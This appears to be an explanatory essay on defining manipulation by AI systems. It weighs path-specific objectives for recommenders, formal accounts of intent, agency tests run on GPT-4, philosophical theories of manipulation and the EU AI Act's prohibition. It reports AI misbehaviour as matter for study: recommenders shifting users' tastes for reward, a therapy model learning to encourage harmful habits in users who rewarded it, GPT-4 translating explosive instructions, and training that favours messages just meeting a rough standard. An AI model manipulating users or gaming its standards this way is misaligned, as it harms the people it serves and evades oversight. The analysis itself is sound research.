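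| Shown today | Reward today | Best reward tomorrow | Ordinary total | Total as though her tastes had not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The service now shows A, because B was ahead only thanks to the change in the user.

But the method does not stop the service from changing her. Suppose there is also a video C, a crime serial with a gripping first episode, which gives a reward of 0.7 today and shifts her tastes just as B does. Its path-specific total is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is higher than A's. The service shows C for today's reward, and her tastes shift anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can be systematic. They imagine a user who, given her current worldview, would be most interested in content that would also radicalize her.

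The service will also take advantage of the change once it has happened. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points and the long way 1, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less reassuring in a video service, which would still get its 0.9 from a user whose tastes it had changed by accident.

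The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides and can think critically, but say stability is hard to prove.

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had introduced two years earlier. Recommenders in the simulation compete for clicks, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The result shows that removing a system's incentive to change people does not necessarily prevent the change. It can't be used to estimate how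 fast real people's tastes change, because the simulation assumes that seeing a topic makes users like it more.

The method is harder to apply to real people because, beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify the effects that a path-specific objective needs. A company can show C to some users and A to others, but it can't observe how someone who watched C would respond if her tastes were what they would have been had she watched A instead. Estimating that response requires a simulation or further assumptions.

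### Choosing what to compare the person with

Every version of this approach needs a *baseline*, an assumption about what the person would have been like otherwise. The choice of baseline doesn't change the ranking of A and B. If the service assumed that the user would come to love crime serials whatever it did, the totals would be 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B, and A would still rank first. The incentive disappears as long as the assumed tastes don't depend on the service's action.

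The baseline does matter when a system has to prepare for a particular kind of person. Suppose the service must decide whether to license more documentaries or more serials. If its designers assume that the user's tastes would have drifted toward serials anyway, it will license more serials.

Farquhar and colleagues consider three options. Designers can freeze the person's state as it is now, apply a rule for how such states usually develop, or estimate how the state would develop under some trustworthy policy. The last option requires the most knowledge, but they regard it as the most principled, and it did slightly better than the others in the simulation, where the comparison policy recommended topics at random.

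Freezing is a poor standard for judging whether a system has manipulated someone. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, such as learning from the news. An alternative baseline is *natural drift*, an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. For a recommender, though, it isn't clear what "without the system" means. The user might see random videos, see the newest ones first, use a competitor's app or go for a walk, and her tastes would develop differently in each case. Natural drift may also be bad. If a user would have become an extremist on her own, a recommender that happened to keep her moderate would have moved her far from the baseline.

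A related proposal is to penalize an AI for any difference between what a person values now and what she would have valued had the AI done nothing. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* attributes this proposal to Max Harms, who made it in 2024. Harms offered it as a stopgap because he did not know how to define the difference between manipulation and good counsel.

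Byrnes objects that plain, true information fails this test. The woman in the earlier example wanted a job abroad until an AI told her that it would end after two years. If the AI had said nothing, she would still want the job, so her desires have moved away from the baseline. The test measures only how far they moved, so it penalizes the AI just as it would if the AI had put her off with a false story about crime in the city.

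Byrnes later added that this objection might be overstated. One possible reply is that the woman's deeper values haven't changed. She wanted steady work all along, and the AI only corrected her belief about whether the job offered it. If the test covers only deeper values, telling her the job's end date passes. But an honest conversation can change deeper values too, and Harms conceded that his penalty would discourage an AI from talking with people about the history of philosophy.

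The test can also miss manipulation. An AI that withheld the end date because it wanted her to take the job would leave her values at the baseline, so it would receive no penalty.

Harms's penalty and path-specific objectives fail in different ways. The video service's ordinary score for C is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so a penalty of more than 0.4 for shifting the user's tastes would make it show A instead. A penalty can therefore prevent side effects that a path-specific objective permits. But it also discourages good influence, whereas a path-specific objective neither rewards nor punishes the AI for changing the woman's mind about the job.

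Another possible baseline Byrnes mentions is what the person would conclude by herself with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. This handles the job example well, since she would eventually have found out about the end date. But he doesn't know how anyone could train the kind of AI he studies to care about something so abstract.

### Did the system intend the change?

The service might show the same video to the same user either to change her tastes or despite changing them. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a way to tell these cases apart without assuming anything about consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley away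 from five people and onto a track where it kills one man. She would have pulled the lever even if this had no effect on the man's survival, so she did not intend his death.

To test formally whether a system intended an outcome, we fix the outcome at the value the chosen action would give it and check whether some alternative action becomes at least as good. The ordinary video service chose B over A. If the user's tastes were going to shift regardless, A would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, more than B's 1.4, and the service would have shown A. By this test, the service intended to shift her tastes.

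Sometimes an agent has several reasons to act and would still act if any one of them were removed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people, when either death would have been reason enough. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if fixed regardless of what the agent does, would remove its reason to act, and they count the agent as intending every outcome in that set.

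Suppose the service can show only video A or video C. Under the ordinary score, fixing the shift in tastes is not enough to make it switch to A, since A would be worth 1.5 and C 1.6. Fixing today's reward alone is not enough either. Fixing both makes A and C equal, so the service intends both. Under the path-specific score, fixing today's reward is enough, because both videos are then worth 1.3, so that service doesn't intend to shift the user's tastes. Both services show her the same video with the same effect, but only the one using the ordinary score intends to change her. Similarly, the volunteer and the campaign office can mail the same appeal after very different searches.

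Criminal lawyers might still say that the path-specific service intends to change the user's tastes. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases definitions for algorithms on the law, which also recognizes *oblique intent*, covering side effects that the agent regards as almost certain. The standard example is a man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if his plan succeeds. Similarly, a service that shows C for today's reward, while predicting that the user's tastes will almost certainly shift, obliquely intends the shift. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

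For *direct intent*, Ashton requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause that result, and aimed at it. The agent can aim at a result as an end or as a necessary means to one. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a service that changes a user's tastes to get more views directly intends that change, even if views are its only goal.

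Ashton would also infer that an agent aimed at a result if it passed up an alternative that was less likely to cause it. This rule is meant to reflect how courts reason when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, but it seems too broad. The bomber could have stayed at home, so the rule implies that he directly intended the passengers' deaths, and few cases would be left to count as oblique intent. The requirement of foresight may be too narrow for some machines, because certain learning algorithms never explicitly predict the effects of their actions.

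Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. After identifying the variable an agent intends to influence, the framework treats the best outcome the agent considers possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. The older definition implies that the recommender intends her to watch by falling asleep, and doesn't intend her to watch because of what it shows her. Ward and colleagues' definition counts only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect. They prove that intention under this definition has the same graphical condition as a control incentive, which is a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility.

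In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender can get a user to watch either by matching her taste for comedy or drama, or by showing her something addictive. Both policies earn the maximum reward, and the recommender can intend her to watch under either one. If only the addictive policy is manipulative, something besides the intention to get a response must make it so. A reason-based account can distinguish the policies by how addiction affects the user's judgment, but the optimization account has no obvious way to distinguish them.

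### Testing whether a system adapts

These definitions assume that an observer knows what the system is maximizing and what it believes. An observer who doesn't know this can instead change the system's environment and see whether its behavior changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behavior if its actions came to have different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because it usually finds cheese there. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe got wider.

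In the video service example, suppose that crime serials stopped changing the user's tastes. If the service then went back to showing A, that would be good evidence that it had shown B in order to change her tastes.

The result depends on what counts as the system. Many systems stop learning when training ends, and a recommender frozen in this way would keep showing B. If the company retrained it on the new users, it would learn to show A. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally is not. They also say that a thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. This supports the wider version of the optimization account, which counts optimization by every process behind a message.

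Language models complicate this analysis because they can respond to new information in a prompt without retraining. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had yet applied causal influence diagrams to them. Ward and colleagues did so the following year, representing a chat as a prompt, a message from the model, a reply from the user and a utility that depends on the reply. They then tried the adaptation test on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. When they told it to make the user say "banana", it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a great choice. If the user had mentioned an apple, it hinted again. By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend "apple".

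In another of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test would imply that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because he already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the new sentence mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than establish that the user already had the knowledge. Someone testing whether a chatbot is steering people toward a purchase would face the same difficulty, because a user who says she has already bought the product also reveals what kind of customer she is.

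## The view that manipulation bypasses or corrupts reasoning

Most philosophers who have tried to define manipulation would say that Ward and colleagues' addictive recommender differs from the one that matches a user's taste in what it does to her thinking, though they disagree about what it has to do. Their definitions form a rough sequence, in which later ones try to repair faults in earlier ones. The same four cases expose most of the faults:

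- During a film, the words "Drink Coke" flash on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and some of the audience go out and buy one.
- A man has visited his mother three weekends running. When he says he will miss the fourth, she sighs that she had better get used to being alone. He knows exactly what she is doing, but he feels guilty and goes.
- A teenager asks for a new phone every evening until her father buys it.
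- A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung. It tells a smoker nothing he didn't already know, but it frightens him and he quits.

People ordinarily call the first three manipulation. Few would say it of the lung picture.

The guilt trip and the nagging are hard cases because they look like pressure. Some writers place manipulation on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug but takes it because refusing is awkward. The encyclopedia notes that most of these writers claim only that some manipulation works by pressure, but anyone who defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning still has to explain those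 cases.

### Bypassing deliberation

The simplest reason-based account is that manipulation produces behavior without any input from the target's deliberation. This account would fit the Coke message well if subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a similar kind of influence that works on unconscious motives.

This account rightly excludes the lung picture from manipulation, but it also excludes the guilt trip and the nagging, since the son and the father both think about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it would exclude all ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya. Cave replies that he never claimed all manipulation was of the kind he describes. This defends his description but leaves most manipulation without a definition.

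A looser version counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This version includes the guilt trip and the nagging, but it also includes the lung picture and dressing up for a job interview, from which the employer learns very little about what the applicant is normally like.

A defender can answer that emotions are often rational. The smoker's fear is a reasonable response to the danger he is in, so the picture engages his reason. This is plausible, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022) similarly point out in *Online manipulation* that a negative emotion can be the rational response to an injustice. But the defender now needs a way to tell good emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is much of what the definition was supposed to provide.

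### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how the target thinks or feels to steer the decision toward his own ends. He can do this without giving the target any false beliefs.

One of their cases is the ride-hailing company Uber, which wants many drivers on the road even when each would earn more if there were fewer. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that he was only $10 away from making $330. He can read the message but may not notice that the target is arbitrary, or that the message exploits people's preoccupation with reaching goals.

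Secrecy alone does not make a message manipulative under this definition. The campaign office in the organ donation example kept its 1,023 rejected drafts secret, but it manipulated its readers only if the appeal also exploited a weakness in their decision-making.

The account matches most people's judgments about the Coke message and the lung picture, because the message is hidden and the picture is in plain view. It has trouble with the other two cases. Anne Barnhill observes, in a passage that Jongepier and Klenk cite, that we can be clearly aware of being manipulated into guilt even as we feel it and act on it. Nagging, too, would hardly work unless the father noticed it.

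Some defenders reply that the influencer's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence isn't. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to deny having that intention. This condition covers the guilt trip, because the mother could say she was only telling her son how she felt, but it doesn't cover the teenager who openly says they want a phone.

Jongepier and Klenk suggest other replies. One is to reclassify open guilt trips and pressure as coercion. But Susser and colleagues themselves describe coercion as restricting a person's acceptable options, and the mother's sigh leaves her son free to stay at home. Another reply is that the son knows about the influence in one sense but loses sight of it while he feels guilty. That may be true of guilt, but it is hard to believe that the father loses sight of a request he has heard every night for a month.

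### Trickery that goes beyond false belief

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads someone astray. He imagines the manipulator adjusting three "levers" in the target: belief, desire and emotion, each with its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should agree with what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move her further from these ideals.

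The ideals of attention let Noggle count some influence as manipulation even though it involves no falsehood. In one of his examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him. The layoffs are a real possibility, but they are irrelevant to whose family the couple should visit.

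Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own ideals of relevance and appropriate emotion. He rejects using the target's standards, and objective standards may not exist. He draws an analogy with lying. Someone who tells you what he sincerely believes isn't lying, even if it is false, and similarly, someone who tries to make you feel what he sincerely thinks you ought to feel isn't manipulating you. Noggle accepts that, on this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating his audience, though he thinks stirring up that fear may be even worse than manipulation.

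This account explains the lung picture better than the earlier accounts do. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the children's suffering warrants. He calls this "non-rational counselling". The lung picture is also counselling if its designers think it makes the smoker no more afraid than the danger warrants. If they think it exaggerates the danger, they are manipulating him.

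A technique, even conditioning, does not by itself determine whether an influence is manipulative. According to a story Noggle repeats, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. The students gave him a desire that didn't match any reason he believed he had. A therapist might use the same method to help a patient want what the patient already believes he has reason to want, and Noggle would not call that manipulation. The Coke message counts as manipulation if the advertiser is trying to produce a craving that goes against what the audience think they have reason to drink.

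The mother is manipulating her son if she thinks he has done enough and wants him to feel guilty anyway, but not if she thinks he is neglecting her. Many people would find it odd that the same sigh can be manipulative from one mother and not from another who merely thinks she is owed more.

Barnhill's version, quoted in the encyclopedia, also requires the target to fall short of such ideals, but in ways that are typically or probably against her self-interest. The two accounts seem to differ over a lung picture that deliberately exaggerates the danger of smoking. It is manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account but probably not on Barnhill's, because the smoker is better off for having quit. Barnhill's restriction is a problem because governments and doctors sometimes influence people for their own good by methods that seem manipulative, and pointing to the benefit doesn't usually settle whether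 they were.

Trickery accounts, which say that manipulation induces a faulty mental state, have the most trouble explaining nagging. A father whose daughter nags him for a phone knows what it costs and that she wants it, and he may feel no emotion except appropriate irritation. Michael Cholbi suggests a way to cover this case. If resisting temptation uses up a person's self-control, persistent nagging could wear the father down until he forms an intention that doesn't reflect his considered values, and that intention would be the faulty mental state.

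### Failing to track reasons, or to respond to them

Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can leave the target's reasoning unimpaired. In an example that Jongepier and Klenk describe, a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that her voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Gorin thinks she has manipulated them. Yet accepting a good argument for a true conclusion is fully reasonable, so she hasn't tried to make them fall short of any ideal for belief.

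A defender of the trickery account could look for a different mistake. The voters probably believe that the politician shares their concern, which matters to them because it suggests what she will do when protecting the environment becomes unpopular. If so, she has misled them about something relevant. But if she would keep her promises even then, it is harder to say what mistake they have made that matters to their vote.

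Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". On a natural reading, influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. The Coke message would be just as effective if the audience had every reason to avoid sugar, the mother would sigh whether or not her son owed her a visit, and the teenager would persist whatever the merits of the phone. A health ministry, by contrast, would presumably withdraw the lung picture if smoking turned out to be harmless. The definition therefore agrees with ordinary judgment in all four cases.

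Gorin's definition looks mainly at the influencer. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish views like Noggle's, on which the manipulator tries to make the target violate a norm, from views on which the manipulator himself violates a norm of proper influence. They put Gorin's view in the latter group, along with Klenk's own account of manipulation as careless influence. Gorin says explicitly that the kind of failure he describes need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. His definition therefore falls between reason-based accounts and the optimization account, because it still refers to reasons but, on it, a sender can manipulate without damaging the target's reasoning.

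In work from 2025, quoted in the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, so that she will fall short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. For example, a son ought to visit his mother because she is ill. If he goes only because she has made him feel like a bad person, he does what he should for the wrong reason.

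Renzo argues that manipulation uses the target's capacity to respond to reasons and turns it against her, rather than bypassing it. This fits the guilt trip well, because the mother relies on her son's conscience to get what she wants. The Coke message, which was the clearest case for the earliest account, is harder to fit. If it moved people's legs toward the counter without involving their agency at all, Renzo's definition would seem to exclude it. He could reply that any realistic version of the message would work by giving people a desire, which they would then weigh along with their other reasons. He could also say that moving someone's legs directly is a different wrong, closer to physical force.

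It remains uncertain whether nagging counts as manipulation on this view. The teenager is so tiresome that she gives her father a real reason to buy the phone, a quiet evening, and he responds to it. Whether he responds badly to reasons depends on which reasons should count. The encyclopedia raises this as a general objection to accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's, since philosophers distinguish objective reasons from subjective ones and moral reasons from prudential ones, and a person can respond well to one kind and badly to another.

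### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with a single definition: manipulation is influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. One kind of mistake is a false belief or an excessive fear. Another is *akrasia*, or weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgment of what is best. People are prone to it when a lesser good is available immediately and a greater one isn't, and Noggle says manipulators exploit this tendency.

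He claims that pressure manipulates people only when, and because, they choose akratically, against their own judgment about what they ought to do. Suppose that when the father gives in, he still thinks he ought not to buy the phone. He buys it because the relief is immediate and the regret will come later. His daughter has induced a mistake without telling him anything false or hiding anything. The account can also explain why an open guilt trip works. The son may know he has done nothing wrong and decide he ought to stay at home, but then go anyway to stop feeling guilty.

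But suppose the father thinks it over and concludes that another month of this would be worse than paying for the phone. If he is right, he has acted on his best judgment and made no mistake, so on Noggle's account his daughter hasn't manipulated him. She has only made refusing more unpleasant. Noggle could say that this is closer to hard bargaining or a mild threat, and that we call it manipulation because nagging usually works in the other way. That won't satisfy someone who thinks the two fathers' daughters have done exactly the same thing. Noggle, describing his own theory in the encyclopedia, acknowledges that the claim about akrasia may not be convincing.

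The accounts compare as follows, with "yes" meaning that an account classifies the case as manipulation:

| Account | Coke message | Guilt trip | Nagging | Lung picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bypasses deliberation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
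| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | If she thinks the guilt is undeserved | Doubtful | Not if its designers think the fear fits the danger |
| Fails to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interferes with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Induces a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes | Yes | If he acts against his own judgment | No |

Four cases aren't enough to decide between the accounts, especially since a defender could reasonably say that ordinary judgment is wrong about one of them. But they do suggest that secrecy and the complete bypassing of thought are common in manipulation but don't define it.

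### What is wrong for the target

Reason-based accounts can explain what the target of manipulation loses. The loss cannot just be harm to her interests, because people object to being manipulated even when it benefits them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that the target loses autonomy, since manipulation thwarts people's capacity to form decisions they can recognize and endorse as their own. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) adds the more practical objection that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake.

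Renzo's explanation applies most directly to well-meant manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Irving is promoting Tonya's own goal, but Renzo would say that he still imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue that goal. This fits the common feeling that Irving did the right thing but that honest persuasion would have been better.

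The optimization account explains less here. If a reader in the second town weighed the office's appeal sensibly and signed up for good reasons, the account's defenders can say only that she trusted the office's choice of facts too much, and defenders of a reason-based account can say that too.

The reason-based explanation has critics too. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, so she remains autonomous, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in the early stages of romance. One reply is that autonomy includes the ability to achieve your chosen ends, which false beliefs make harder. Shlomo Cohen, in an exchange with Noggle for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation. People often make mistakes without anyone wronging them, while being manipulated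 can feel like a violation.

Sophie Gibert argues in a 2023 article that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because of what it does to the target's deliberation. If she is right, the accounts in this section may still identify manipulation correctly, but they don't explain what makes wrongful cases wrong. Gibert would have to find an independent right behind every such case, though, and it isn't obvious which right the mother's sigh infringes.

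### Judging the exchange itself

Another advantage of reason-based accounts is that people can often apply them without knowing how a message was made. Someone reading a conversation between a chatbot and a customer can check whether the chatbot's claims were true, whether it left out something important, and whether the alarm it raised was proportionate to the risk. She would need to see the rejected drafts or the score used in training to conclude much under the optimization account.

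Some versions have less of this advantage than others. Gorin and Renzo both require the influencer to act deliberately, and Noggle's 1996 account requires more. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, an observer has to find out how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects his words to have. Noggle concludes that societies would do better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to punish manipulation, which is of little use to someone auditing a language model. Definitions that apply an outside standard to the target's beliefs and emotions are easier to use, but they may still require knowledge of the target. For example, a transcript of the nagging wouldn't show whether the father gave in against his better judgment.

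AI researchers have mostly adopted the content of these accounts while putting less emphasis on intention. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) say that a language agent manipulates a human when the human responds in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of three reasons: the agent has bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or the human is under pressure because the agent will make them worse off if they don't comply.

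This definition covers the Coke message, the guilt trip and the nagging in turn, provided that the influencer benefits, and it excludes the lung picture. But because it joins the philosophers' accounts with "or", it doesn't explain what the three routes have in common. The last route also covers outright coercion, since a threat to delete someone's files is a penalty for not complying. These problems may not matter much to a designer who wants to prevent all of these kinds of influence.

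*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists mechanisms through which a model may persuade people, including building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalizing its messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies such as inducing guilt or fear, and altering how it presents a choice. A developer can look for the features behind each mechanism, such as flattery or a memory of the user's past conversations, and try to reduce them. But flattery and personalization also occur in honest conversations, so finding them doesn't establish that a model has damaged anyone's reasoning.

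### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, turns a reason-based account into law. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The distortion must result from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

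Because the rule covers a system's objective or its effect, a regulator could rely either on what the system was designed to do, perhaps by examining the score its designers chose, or on what it did to its users. In both cases, the rule also requires an impaired decision and significant harm. An AI system that flashed "Drink Coke" at a cinema audience would use a technique the Act names, but would probably be legal because buying a Coke is not a significant harm. The donor campaign's search through 1,024 drafts would not break the rule by itself either, however strong the optimization pressure.

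The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibition in February 2025. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The guidelines treat this as permitted because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Most of the philosophers' accounts would allow the lung picture because it leaves the smoker's reasoning intact or improves it. The Commission instead allows the chatbot because it does the smoker no significant harm, and that reasoning would also excuse a good deal of well-meant manipulation.

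Under the guidelines, the word "purposefully" does not exempt a system just because nobody designed it to manipulate. A system can fall under the prohibition if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because people gave them good ratings during training. A commercial chatbot that behaved like Williams and colleagues' therapy model, which learned to encourage harmful habits in the few users who would reward it, could therefore be illegal even if its developer did not intend this.

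## The view that manipulation has no exact definition

Among the reason-based accounts, only Gorin's agrees with ordinary judgment about the Coke message, the guilt trip, the nagging and the lung picture, but it does worse on other cases. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that a friendly pat on the shoulder can encourage a colleague without tracking any reason she has to feel encouraged, and nobody would call that manipulation.

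Other definitions have had similar trouble. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, D'Ambrosio recalls proposing that manipulators are false friends, who pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own ends at someone else's expense. Several people objected, each in a completely different way. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will fit.

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has no exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she listed features that people associate with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and interference with rational deliberation. She claimed that no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative, and called this "combinatorial vagueness".

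### A cluster of resembling cases

Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, develops the idea into a full theory. He begins with counterexamples to the best existing definitions.

In one example, Daphne will benefit if Gabby picks option D over option A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne first persuades her to take B. Once Gabby has settled into B, Daphne gives her reasons to move to C, and later from C to D. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her, although Gabby reasoned well at each step and ended up with something she was happy with. If Cohen is right, manipulation doesn't require the target to make a mistake.

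In another example, a passerby asks a grumpy man whether a street leads to the market. The man knows that it does but says he has no idea, because he wants to avoid a conversation. He deliberately caused a false belief, yet Cohen denies that he manipulated the passerby, since the man gave no thought to how the passerby's mind works and had no plan for him.

A third example concerns how people apply a definition. David tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet useful people at a party. He hopes she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked for David's advice, but does if David sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him. Gorin's full definition has separate conditions for bad reasons and for ulterior motives, but it does not specify which condition to use in each version. We decide by our sense of what matters between David and Dina.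 Cohen concludes that people need some practical grasp of manipulation before they can apply a definition of it.

These examples support the view only if readers share the intuitions behind them, and Cohen accepts that readers will disagree about some. Someone could reasonably say that David manipulated Dina a little in both versions. The failure of past definitions is also fairly weak evidence, since philosophers published very little on the subject before the 2000s.

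Cohen's alternative is to treat manipulation as a *cluster concept*. Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous example was the concept of a game. Chess, football and patience resemble one another in overlapping ways, but there may be no feature that all games share and nothing else has. Cohen lists ten features for manipulation:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
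- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

No feature on the list is necessary for manipulation. The more of the listed features a case has, the closer it is to a typical case, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

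A list of ten features doesn't explain why they belong together. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen proposes that a metaphor unites them. We call influence manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". Conversations usually mix argument with other kinds of influence, and most of the time we notice nothing wrong. If flattery gets heavier or timing more calculated, at some point we start to see one person as operating the other.

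The metaphor suits the campaign office in the organ donation example, which tried 1,024 inputs and kept the one with the best predicted output. Its appeal has some of the ten features, such as an intense intention and a method that readers wouldn't expect, but it may not exploit a vulnerability or subvert anyone's reasoning. On Cohen's view, it is probably a borderline case. That seems to fit how people react to the appeal, but it won't help someone decide whether to allow it. The theory has no weights for the features, so two people could agree on which of the ten the appeal has and still disagree about whether it is manipulative.

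### Settling moral and legal questions anyway

Other writers think we can do without a definition, whether or not one is possible. Anne Barnhill recommends finding the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Cohen discusses her example of a couple arguing about whether to take the family camping. The partner in favor calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and the other partner correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The couple could argue at length about whether this was manipulation. Barnhill would have them ask instead whether it is acceptable to recruit the children during a disagreement, a question they have some chance of settling.

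Sophie Gibert similarly holds that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. This fits her claim that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. In a summary of her article on the German social science website Soziopolis, she identifies the rights in question as rights against interference by other people. If the office infringed such a right, it wronged its readers whether or not its appeal counts as manipulation.

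Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law that covers only the forms a government ought to regulate. Under his earlier working definition, which Cohen quotes, influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and he intentionally left the meaning of "sufficiently" open.

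A court can work with a word like "manipulation" that has no exact definition, because judges settle what it means one case at a time. Relying on such a word is riskier when training an AI system. If designers penalize a model for messages that fall below some rough standard and reward it for sales, training will favor messages that sell well and just meet the standard, which are the messages a rough standard is least reliable for judging.

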